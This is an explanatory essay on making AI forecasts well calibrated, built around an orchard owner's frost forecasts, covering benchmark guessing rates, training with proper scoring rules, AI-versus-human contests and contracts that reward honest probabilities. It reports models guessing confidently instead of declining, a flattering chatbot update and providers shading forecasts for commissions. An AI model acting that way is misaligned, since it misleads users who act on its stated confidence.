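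A penalty of 4 points suits the orchard owner. When an assistant tells the owner not to worry, the owner saves $2,000 of fuel if the advice is right and loses $8,000 if it is wrong, which is the value of the lost crop less the fuel saved. The assistant should therefore give that advice only when the chance of a frost-free night is above 80%, which matches the 20% chance of frost at which the crop is worth protecting. The neighbour with older equipment saves $4,000 or loses $6,000, and so needs a penalty of 1.5. No single penalty or piece of advice suits both growers, because protecting the crop costs them different amounts.

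Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores the tests that dominate the rankings. They think adding separate tests for made-up facts would not be enough while the main tests still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight well-known tests, in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Some tests should arguably continue to give no penalty for wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test that does penalise them, it noted that an attempt that might fail is still useful in some kinds of work, such as programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but an orchard owner can't check a frost forecast until it is too late to light the heaters.

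### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test made up of factual questions about subjects such as law, health and engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The test is one of nine in the firm's overall ranking, which gives developers some reason to discourage wild guesses.

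Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

| Model and effort setting | Reported in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |
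| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |

Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor. Google's Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, 10 percentage points more than Argon, but it also guesses more. The effort setting also affects the rate, which falls to 4% for Carbon at medium effort.

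A model can lead the test while guessing often. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Argon answers about 2% incorrectly. A user who asks a question that neither model can answer correctly is much more likely to get a false answer from Fable.

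The guessing rate does not measure calibration, because the models don't have to give probabilities. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with 20% confidence and gets 20 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%, because it declined none of the 80 questions it got wrong. Another model might decline 960 of 1,000 questions, answer the other 40 with 99% confidence, and get half of those right. Its guessing rate is only 2%, although it is badly calibrated.

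Forecasting also differs from recalling facts. Nobody knows at sunset whether it will freeze, and a service that declined to answer for that reason would be no use to the owner. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same guessing rate, but GPT-6 Astra was better calibrated in the forecasting test by Wang and colleagues.

### Training on what happened

A developer can reward forecasts directly by scoring each probability against the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win Portugal's presidential election. The model saw only articles published before a cut-off date, which was 7 to 90 days before the answer was due.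 The researchers trained it on 7,076 questions and kept 965 for testing.

For each training question, the model wrote eight responses, each with reasoning that ended in a probability. The software scored only the probabilities, not the reasoning, by comparing them with the outcome. It then adjusted the model to make the responses that scored above average more likely.

On any one question, this method favours whichever forecast came closest to what happened, even if that was luck. Suppose the true chance of frost each night is 30%, and compare forecasts of 10% and 30%. The 10% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08 when there is no frost, and the 30% forecast is better by 0.32 when there is. The 10% forecast therefore scores better on about seven nights out of ten, but the 30% forecast is 0.04 ahead on average because its margin is larger on the other three. A count of thumbs-up ratings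 would record only which forecast did better each night, not by how much, so it would favour the 10% forecast.

Turtel and colleagues trained separate copies of the model with five proper scores: the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, and two from the beta family. One of the beta scores gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and the other to errors near 50%. The table shows the results on the 965 test questions. Calibration error is again the average gap across ten groups of forecasts, and discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

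| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

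Training with each of the five rewards produced a statistically significant improvement in the Brier score. The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the test questions, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The skill score, which is the percentage improvement over that constant forecast, was about 9% for the original model and about 19% for the Brier-trained model.

Most of the visible gain was in calibration, where logarithmic training cut the average gap from 11 percentage points to about 4. With 965 forecasts spread evenly over the groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points, so there may be little left to correct on questions of this kind. Discrimination improved much less, which makes sense if the model mainly learned how much confidence its evidence justified.

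The comparison between the five scores is less reliable. For most scores the researchers trained only one copy, and chance affects how each training run turns out. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier training three times each, the logarithmic copies had the lower average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and discrimination was identical. They also used the same settings for every score, which may have suited some better than others. The amount of text the copies generated varied about sevenfold.

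The study tested one model on one set of news questions, with instructions to give a well-calibrated forecast. It did not test whether the improvement would last if a developer trained the model on users' approval, or whether it would carry over to a casual question about frost. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

One difference between the rewards persisted across the repeated runs. According to a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained copies made better use of relevant information, while the copies trained with the logarithmic reward gave less erratic forecasts. An owner who asks once and acts on the answer benefits from less erratic forecasts. A provider can also make forecasts less erratic by asking the model several times and taking the median. Taking the median of five answers from the Brier-trained model improved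 its Brier score from 0.1655 to 0.1610.

But five answers cost five times as much as one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, with 2,000 tokens per answer, a frost app would pay 40 cents per forecast instead of 8. If the app charges growers $1 per forecast, it would spend an extra 32 cents, almost a third of its fee, on an improvement that no single customer could detect.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

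Forecasting contests score every entrant against outcomes, so they show what AI systems can do when they are judged on accuracy. In the latest contest, described earlier and run by the forecasting website Metaculus, ten professionals narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots. By Wilson's figures, if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 1.25 points in the spring, and their improvement since then could also easily be luck.

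Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a customer who picked an AI forecaster at random could not have counted on professional quality.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

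The Forecasting Research Institute based its July finding of likely parity on evidence from ForecastBench, which is more disputed. Two papers from Good Judgment criticize the benchmark. *Not So Fast* objects that it compares the newest AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but both points are sound. The Metaculus results avoid the first problem because they use new human forecasts, but they can't show how either side does over several years.

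Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had improved on that price. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 scored worse than if they had copied the price, and none was reliably better once he allowed for the number of comparisons. An AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest. An owner who can see a busy market in the same event may therefore gain little by also asking an AI system, though such a market is unlikely to exist for frost in one valley.

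These results suggest that a lack of ability does not fully explain poor probabilities. The strongest entrants are mostly specialised systems built to be scored, but nobody scores a chatbot's answer to the same question in a private conversation.

### Whether engagement makes calibration worse

There is little direct evidence that rewarding engagement worsens calibration. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes flattery but reports no measurements of stated probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* measures hedging, and the guessing rates come from factual questions. The closest parallel, The Weather Channel's exaggerated chances of rain, comes from outside AI, and even there the editing software may explain much of the error.

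Commercial incentives could also favor honesty. In experiments that Raftery reviewed, people trusted forecasts more when they came with accurate probabilities, and a subscriber who loses a crop after a confident assurance may cancel. This gives a subscription business some reason to be honest about the risk of frost, because the subscriber sees the result by morning. It has less reason to be honest about something like next year's apple prices, because the subscriber may have left or forgotten the forecast before the answer is known.

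Researchers could adapt Turtel and colleagues' method to test how rewards affect calibration. They would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one with the Brier score and the other with users' ratings or return visits, and then compare their calibration on events neither had seen. Comparing companies instead would not settle the question, because a chatbot funded by advertising and one funded by subscriptions also differ in their models, their users and the questions they receive.

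## Arrangements that would reward AI providers for calibration

An AI provider that charges a subscription or usage fee earns about the same whether frost follows its 10% forecasts on one night in ten or three nights in ten. Five arrangements could make better calibration more profitable: a public register of scored forecasts, a fee that falls when forecasts score badly, a share in the user's losses, a bond that pays out for miscalibration, and a separation between forecasting and selling.

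| Arrangement | Does it reward honesty? | Main way to game it | Can the provider afford it? | Does it compensate the user? | Does it work for rare or distant events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Yes, if customers look at the scores | Copying other forecasts | Yes | No | Slowly |
| Score-based fee | Yes, if no other income depends on the forecast | Choosing an easy benchmark | Yes, with a fair benchmark | Partly | With the right score and a long contract |
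| Shared loss | Only about the user's decision | Turning away risky cases | Yes, with many independent customers | Partly | Yes, if the provider stays solvent |
| Bond | Only near the edge of the agreed band | Adding easy forecasts | Yes, if the bond is small | A little | Poorly |
| Separation from sales | It removes a reason to lie | Selling through a related company | Depends on the income it gives up | Only after a breach of duty | Yes |

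### A public register

Under this arrangement, the frost service would send each forecast, worded precisely enough to check, to an independent body before sunset. The next morning, the body would publish the forecast beside the outcome and update the service's Brier score. Growers would still have a reason to subscribe because the body would publish forecasts only after the event.

ForecastBench already keeps a record of this kind for AI systems. Its questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, sees no risk that a model learned the answers in training. Tests on past events are less trustworthy. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats claims that AI beat superforecasters in such tests as inconclusive, because many of the researchers admit to problems with leaked information.

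The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, makes new systems wait 50 days before they join its main ranking. An early ranking, based only on questions drawn from databases, usually includes them after about ten days. A provider that replaces its model every few months could therefore have a useful record for each version, but not on longer-range questions such as next year's apple prices.

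ForecastBench also discourages systems from skipping hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that a system must answer 95% of the questions to appear in the ranking, and that the organisers count each missing answer as a forecast of 50%. If a model estimates the chance of an event at 5%, skipping that question would worsen its expected Brier score on it by about 0.20.

Copying the crowd is harder to prevent because forecasters see the crowd's earlier price on some questions. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without that price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. A register should therefore publish the score for copying the price next to every forecaster's result.

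A contract that tied fees to the published index could also penalise forecasters for changes in the mix of questions. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024, because the organisers rescaled the index as the mix changed.

ForecastBench scores whatever a team submits, which may be better than the answers its ordinary customers get. Bickel and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of rain forecasts by copying the forecasts from the providers' public websites each day. The people running a register could put its questions to chatbots through ordinary accounts. The researchers told CustomWeather's founder, Geoff Flint, that the company's forecasts for a week or more ahead had almost nothing to do with whether it rained. He replied that the method "obviously needs improvement".

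A register costs providers little, but it does not compensate an orchard owner whose blossom has frozen. It rewards calibration only if customers choose providers by their scores.

### A fee that depends on the score

Finance has long used performance-based fees. Under American law, a mutual fund's adviser can generally charge one only if it falls for underperforming an agreed index as much as it rises for outperforming it. A frost-forecasting service could accept similar terms, with the Brier score in place of investment returns.

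The owner could pay the service a fixed fee minus b times the Brier score. In the earlier example, stating 10% instead of 30% would then cost the service 0.04 × b on average, so b must be $25,000 to match the owner's $1,000 loss. With b at $25,000, one frost after an honest 10% forecast would cost the service $20,250.

A much smaller b is enough if none of the service's other income depends on the forecast, because the service then only loses money by giving a false number. A larger b is necessary only if advertising or commissions reward a different answer, or if good forecasts are expensive to produce.

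Many customers can share the cost of that work. With one orchard, b had to be about $6,700 for $10,000 of sensors to pay for themselves. If 1,000 growers in the valley rely on the same forecast, b only has to be about $7 in each contract.

A benchmark makes a large b more affordable. The owner can pay the service b times its improvement in Brier score over a constant 15% forecast, and charge it when it does worse, instead of charging for the whole score. The service cannot affect the constant forecast's score, so it still does best by reporting the probability it believes. The table shows the payments for b = $25,000, rounded to the nearest dollar.

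| Forecast | Outcome | Charge without a benchmark | Payment with the 15% benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No frost | $250 | Service receives $313 |
| 10% | Frost | $20,250 | Service pays $2,188 |
| 30% | No frost | $2,250 | Service pays $1,688 |
| 30% | Frost | $12,250 | Service receives $5,813 |

Over the 200 spring nights, the accurate service would earn $37,500 on average under this contract and save the owner $50,000. It would still need some reserves because, if the nights are independent, it would have about a one in fifteen chance of ending the period owing the owner money.

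The two sides would have to agree on the benchmark, and a provider would benefit from one that is easy to beat. If the contract used 50% instead of 15%, a service that knew only the base rate could collect about $3,060 a night by always forecasting 15%.

Faulty records also distort the incentive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that scoring rules stop being strictly proper when some recorded outcomes are wrong. If the thermometer is wrong about frost one night in twenty, whether or not there was frost, a service that believes the chance of frost is 10% gets its best expected score by stating 14%.

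The contract pays the owner only $2,188 towards a $10,000 loss. It should use the logarithmic score for rare disasters, because even with b at $25,000, stating 0.1% instead of 1% adds only about $2 to the average Brier charge. For distant events, a third party would have to hold the money until the outcome is known, in case the provider closes first.

### A share in the user's losses

The service could instead bear a fixed share of the payments under the two-sided liability rule described earlier. With a 10% share, it would pay $200 for a false alarm and $800 for a missed frost, so it would still want the owner to apply the 20% threshold correctly.

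If the contract charged the service $1,000 for a missed frost, ignoring the fuel the owner saved, the service would do best to warn the owner whenever the chance of frost was above 16.7%. Fixing both amounts in advance also stops the owner from gaining by exaggerating the damage or neglecting the heaters.

Over the 200 nights, the accurate service would pay $19,000, or $95 a night. It would have to add that to its price, which the owner would get back on average. A service that forecast 15% every night would pay $24,000. The $5,000 difference would not cover $10,000 of sensors, so the share would have to be at least 20% to make the sensors worth buying.

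Like the full two-sided rule, this arrangement does not reward precision away from the threshold. A service that estimates a 25% probability can state 60% at no extra cost, but a neighbour whose threshold is 40% would then spend $4,000 to avoid an average loss of $2,500. A small additional payment based on the Brier score would give the service a reason to state its actual estimate.

The company Riskified uses AI to forecast whether online orders are fraudulent. According to its *Form 20-F* for 2025, it charges merchants a percentage of the value of the orders it approves. If an approved order proves fraudulent, Riskified refunds the lost sale, usually as a credit on future invoices. These refunds amounted to between 40% and 42% of its billings in each of the past three years.

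So Riskified pays for missed fraud, while a false alarm costs it only the fee. Suppose the fee is 1% and the merchant makes a $20 profit on a $100 order. Riskified would earn $1 by approving the order but lose $100 if it was fraudulent, so it would want to decline any order with more than about a 1% chance of fraud. The merchant would make money on average from orders with any chance of fraud below 20%. Riskified can narrow this gap by guaranteeing approval rates in its contracts, and it charges more where the risk of fraud is higher.

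Riskified's accounts offer some evidence on whether a forecaster can afford to give refunds. The company lost $59.0 million in 2023 and $27.6 million in 2025, although its operations brought in cash in both years. Its fees more than covered the refunds, and heavy spending on research, sales and administration also contributed to the losses.

A small stake in the outcome can be too weak to offset the incentive created by a fee based on volume. Upstart, whose AI forecasts whether borrowers will repay, charges lenders fees when they make loans and held 10% of 2024's lending on its own balance sheet, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year. If such a company earned a 5% fee and kept a tenth of every loan, a loan expected to lose 20% of its value would cost it 2% of the loan amount. That is less than the fee, so the company would still profit from arranging the loan.

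### A bond or warranty

A bond would make the service's liability depend on its record over many forecasts instead of the outcome of any one night. Suppose the service deposits $50,000 with a third party and issues 1,000 forecasts of a 10% chance of a freeze in one spring, for stations far enough apart that the outcomes are nearly independent. The 99% band described earlier runs from about 7.6% to 12.4%, so the bond pays out if a freeze follows fewer than 76 or more than 124 of the forecasts.

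If the true chance was 30%, there would be about 300 frosts, and the service would almost certainly lose the bond. A calibrated service would lose it by bad luck about once in a hundred springs. If the contract tested ten different probabilities this way, that risk would rise to almost one in ten, which would cost a calibrated service nearly $5,000 a spring on average.

The all-or-nothing payment weakens the incentive. A service just outside the band can add false 10% forecasts on safe nights until its record falls within the band, and one far outside faces no further penalty if its forecasts get worse. A service that forecasts the base rate every night would also keep its bond, so the contract should require a Brier score better than the base rate's by a set margin.

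When there are few forecasts, calibration tests can favour a less informed forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of choosing a pope from 100 candidates. One forecaster gives every candidate 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of its 10% forecasts comes true, so it looks miscalibrated, but its total Brier penalty is lower, at about 0.85 against 0.99 for the first.

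One warranty can protect growers with different costs. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error under the Brier score shrinks towards zero, so does its error under every other proper score with limited penalties. This excludes the logarithmic score, whose penalties are unlimited. The guarantee is looser for the other scores, because cutting the Brier error by a factor of 100 cuts the limit on their errors by only a factor of ten.

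Google offers a simpler warranty on some flights from the United States. When its algorithms predict with high confidence that a fare will not fall before departure, Google marks the fare and pays the difference if it does, up to $500 a year for each user. The guarantee is free, but Google chooses which forecasts it covers. The programme's terms also allow Google to calculate the price difference itself and to end the guarantee even after a customer has booked (Google, 2024). A calibration bond would need an outside body to hold the money and record how often frost occurred.

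The $50,000 bond would pay only $50 each if it were divided among 1,000 growers. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) proposes a warranty that protects each user fully, in which the forecaster accepts bets at the probability it states. After a 10% forecast of frost, a grower who would lose $10,000 to frost leaves the crop unprotected and agrees to pay the forecaster $1,000 if there is no frost and to receive $9,000 if there is. Either way the grower ends up $1,000 worse off, which is the average loss that a 10% chance implies.

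On average, the service breaks even if the 10% forecast is correct and loses $2,000 a night if the true chance is 30%. An owner who could already see ice on the trees might exploit a low forecast by betting on frost. Zhao and Ermon's method protects the forecaster with a margin that grows after losses and shrinks after gains. With a margin of two percentage points, the owner would pay $1,200 on a night without frost and receive $8,800 on a night with frost.

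Zhao and Ermon prove that the forecaster's average loss per bet shrinks towards zero, even if users try to exploit the forecaster. But halving the guaranteed limit on that loss takes roughly 16 times as many bets. They also used real flight records from 2015 to simulate an airline that let passengers insure against delays at odds based on its own forecasts. The airline's revenue rose because passengers who distrusted its forecasts became more willing to fly. The passengers were simulated, so this does not show that real ones would buy the insurance.

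The bets alone do not make the service honest. An owner who only wants cover against frost will not bet against it, so a service that estimates a 10% chance of frost can state 19% and expect to gain $900 a night. Zhao and Ermon's method aims for a forecaster that neither wins nor loses money in the long run. An auditor could enforce this by making the service return persistent profits to its customers.

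### Separating forecasts from sales

A provider that shares the owner's losses may still gain more by misleading the owner. Suppose the service bears 10% of the losses and earns a $100 commission when the owner buys heater fuel. On a night with a 15% chance of frost, an honest forecast costs the service $120 on average. A forecast of 20% costs it $170, or $70 after the commission, so the service will state at least 20% whenever the true chance is above 10%. If it bore all of the losses, it would still do so whenever the true chance was above 19%.

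The owner could deduct the commission from the service's pay, as Boutilier suggested, but would first have to know about it. A ban on commissions is simpler. A 2014 SEC rule takes a similar approach to credit ratings, barring an agency from issuing a rating if someone who helped determine it also takes part in sales or marketing.

Separating forecasting from sales removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't reward accuracy. A service funded by flat subscriptions can still neglect its sensors. It may also adjust its numbers to please its audience. The Weather Channel did this when it avoided forecasts of 50%, even though it earned no commission on products its forecasts might help sell. Bickel and colleagues concluded that this policy significantly reduced the quality of its forecasts.

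Lawmakers could go further and require AI providers to act in the user's interest. American investment advisers have this duty, called a fiduciary duty, to their clients. For a frost service, it would rule out exaggerating the risk to sell fuel. But a provider that thought the owner too relaxed about frost might state 25% when it believed 15%, for the owner's good. The duty would therefore also need to require the provider to state the probability it believes and to keep its internal estimates so that a court could check.

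The cost of the ban depends on the business. An app that charges $1 a forecast would lose little by giving up 2 cents of advertising per visit, while a free chatbot might have to start charging or close. A company could also evade the ban by letting a related firm sell the fuel, so the ban would have to cover payments within the same group.

### Objections to the arrangements

If AI providers chose and paid the body that scores their forecasts, it would be tempted to score them favorably, just as a credit rating agency is tempted to favor the borrowers who pay it. A levy on all providers, with a public authority choosing the scorer, would avoid this, but it would also charge providers whose forecasts are already good.

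Some of the arrangements would be harder for small firms. Riskified reports that its refund costs usually become less volatile as it grows, which gives a large forecaster an advantage in sharing losses. A start-up might also struggle to set aside a $50,000 bond. But a register could help it, because a few months of good scores would give customers a reason to trust a company they had never heard of.

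An outside scorer needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so providers can keep their models secret. Users have a stronger case for privacy than providers do, because a business owner who asks a chatbot about next year's apple prices, for example, may reveal plans that a competitor would like to know. The scorer could protect users by writing its own test questions, but a provider that recognised them might answer them more carefully than its customers' questions.

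Charging for bad forecasts can also lead providers to decline difficult ones. Under a plain Brier charge, an honest forecast of 50% costs the provider 0.25 × b on average, so it would do better financially by not forecasting. The benchmark largely solves this problem, because an honest forecaster expects to receive b times the squared gap between its own probability and the benchmark, which is never negative. Contracts that share losses would need a commitment similar to Riskified's guaranteed approval rates, such as a promise to issue a forecast every night in April.

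Much of the advice people want from AI systems has no outcome that anyone can score. Suppose the owner asks whether to replace the apple trees with cherries. A register could score the forecasts of cherry prices and spring frosts used in the answer, but if the owner switches, nobody will learn what the apples would have earned. Of the five arrangements, only the duty to act in the user's interest covers such advice directly.

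Scoring may also encourage providers to be vague. If only numerical forecasts are scored, a service can avoid a penalty by saying that "frost is possible". A contract can require a probability for every event on an agreed list, but no one could list in advance every kind of question a general chatbot answers.
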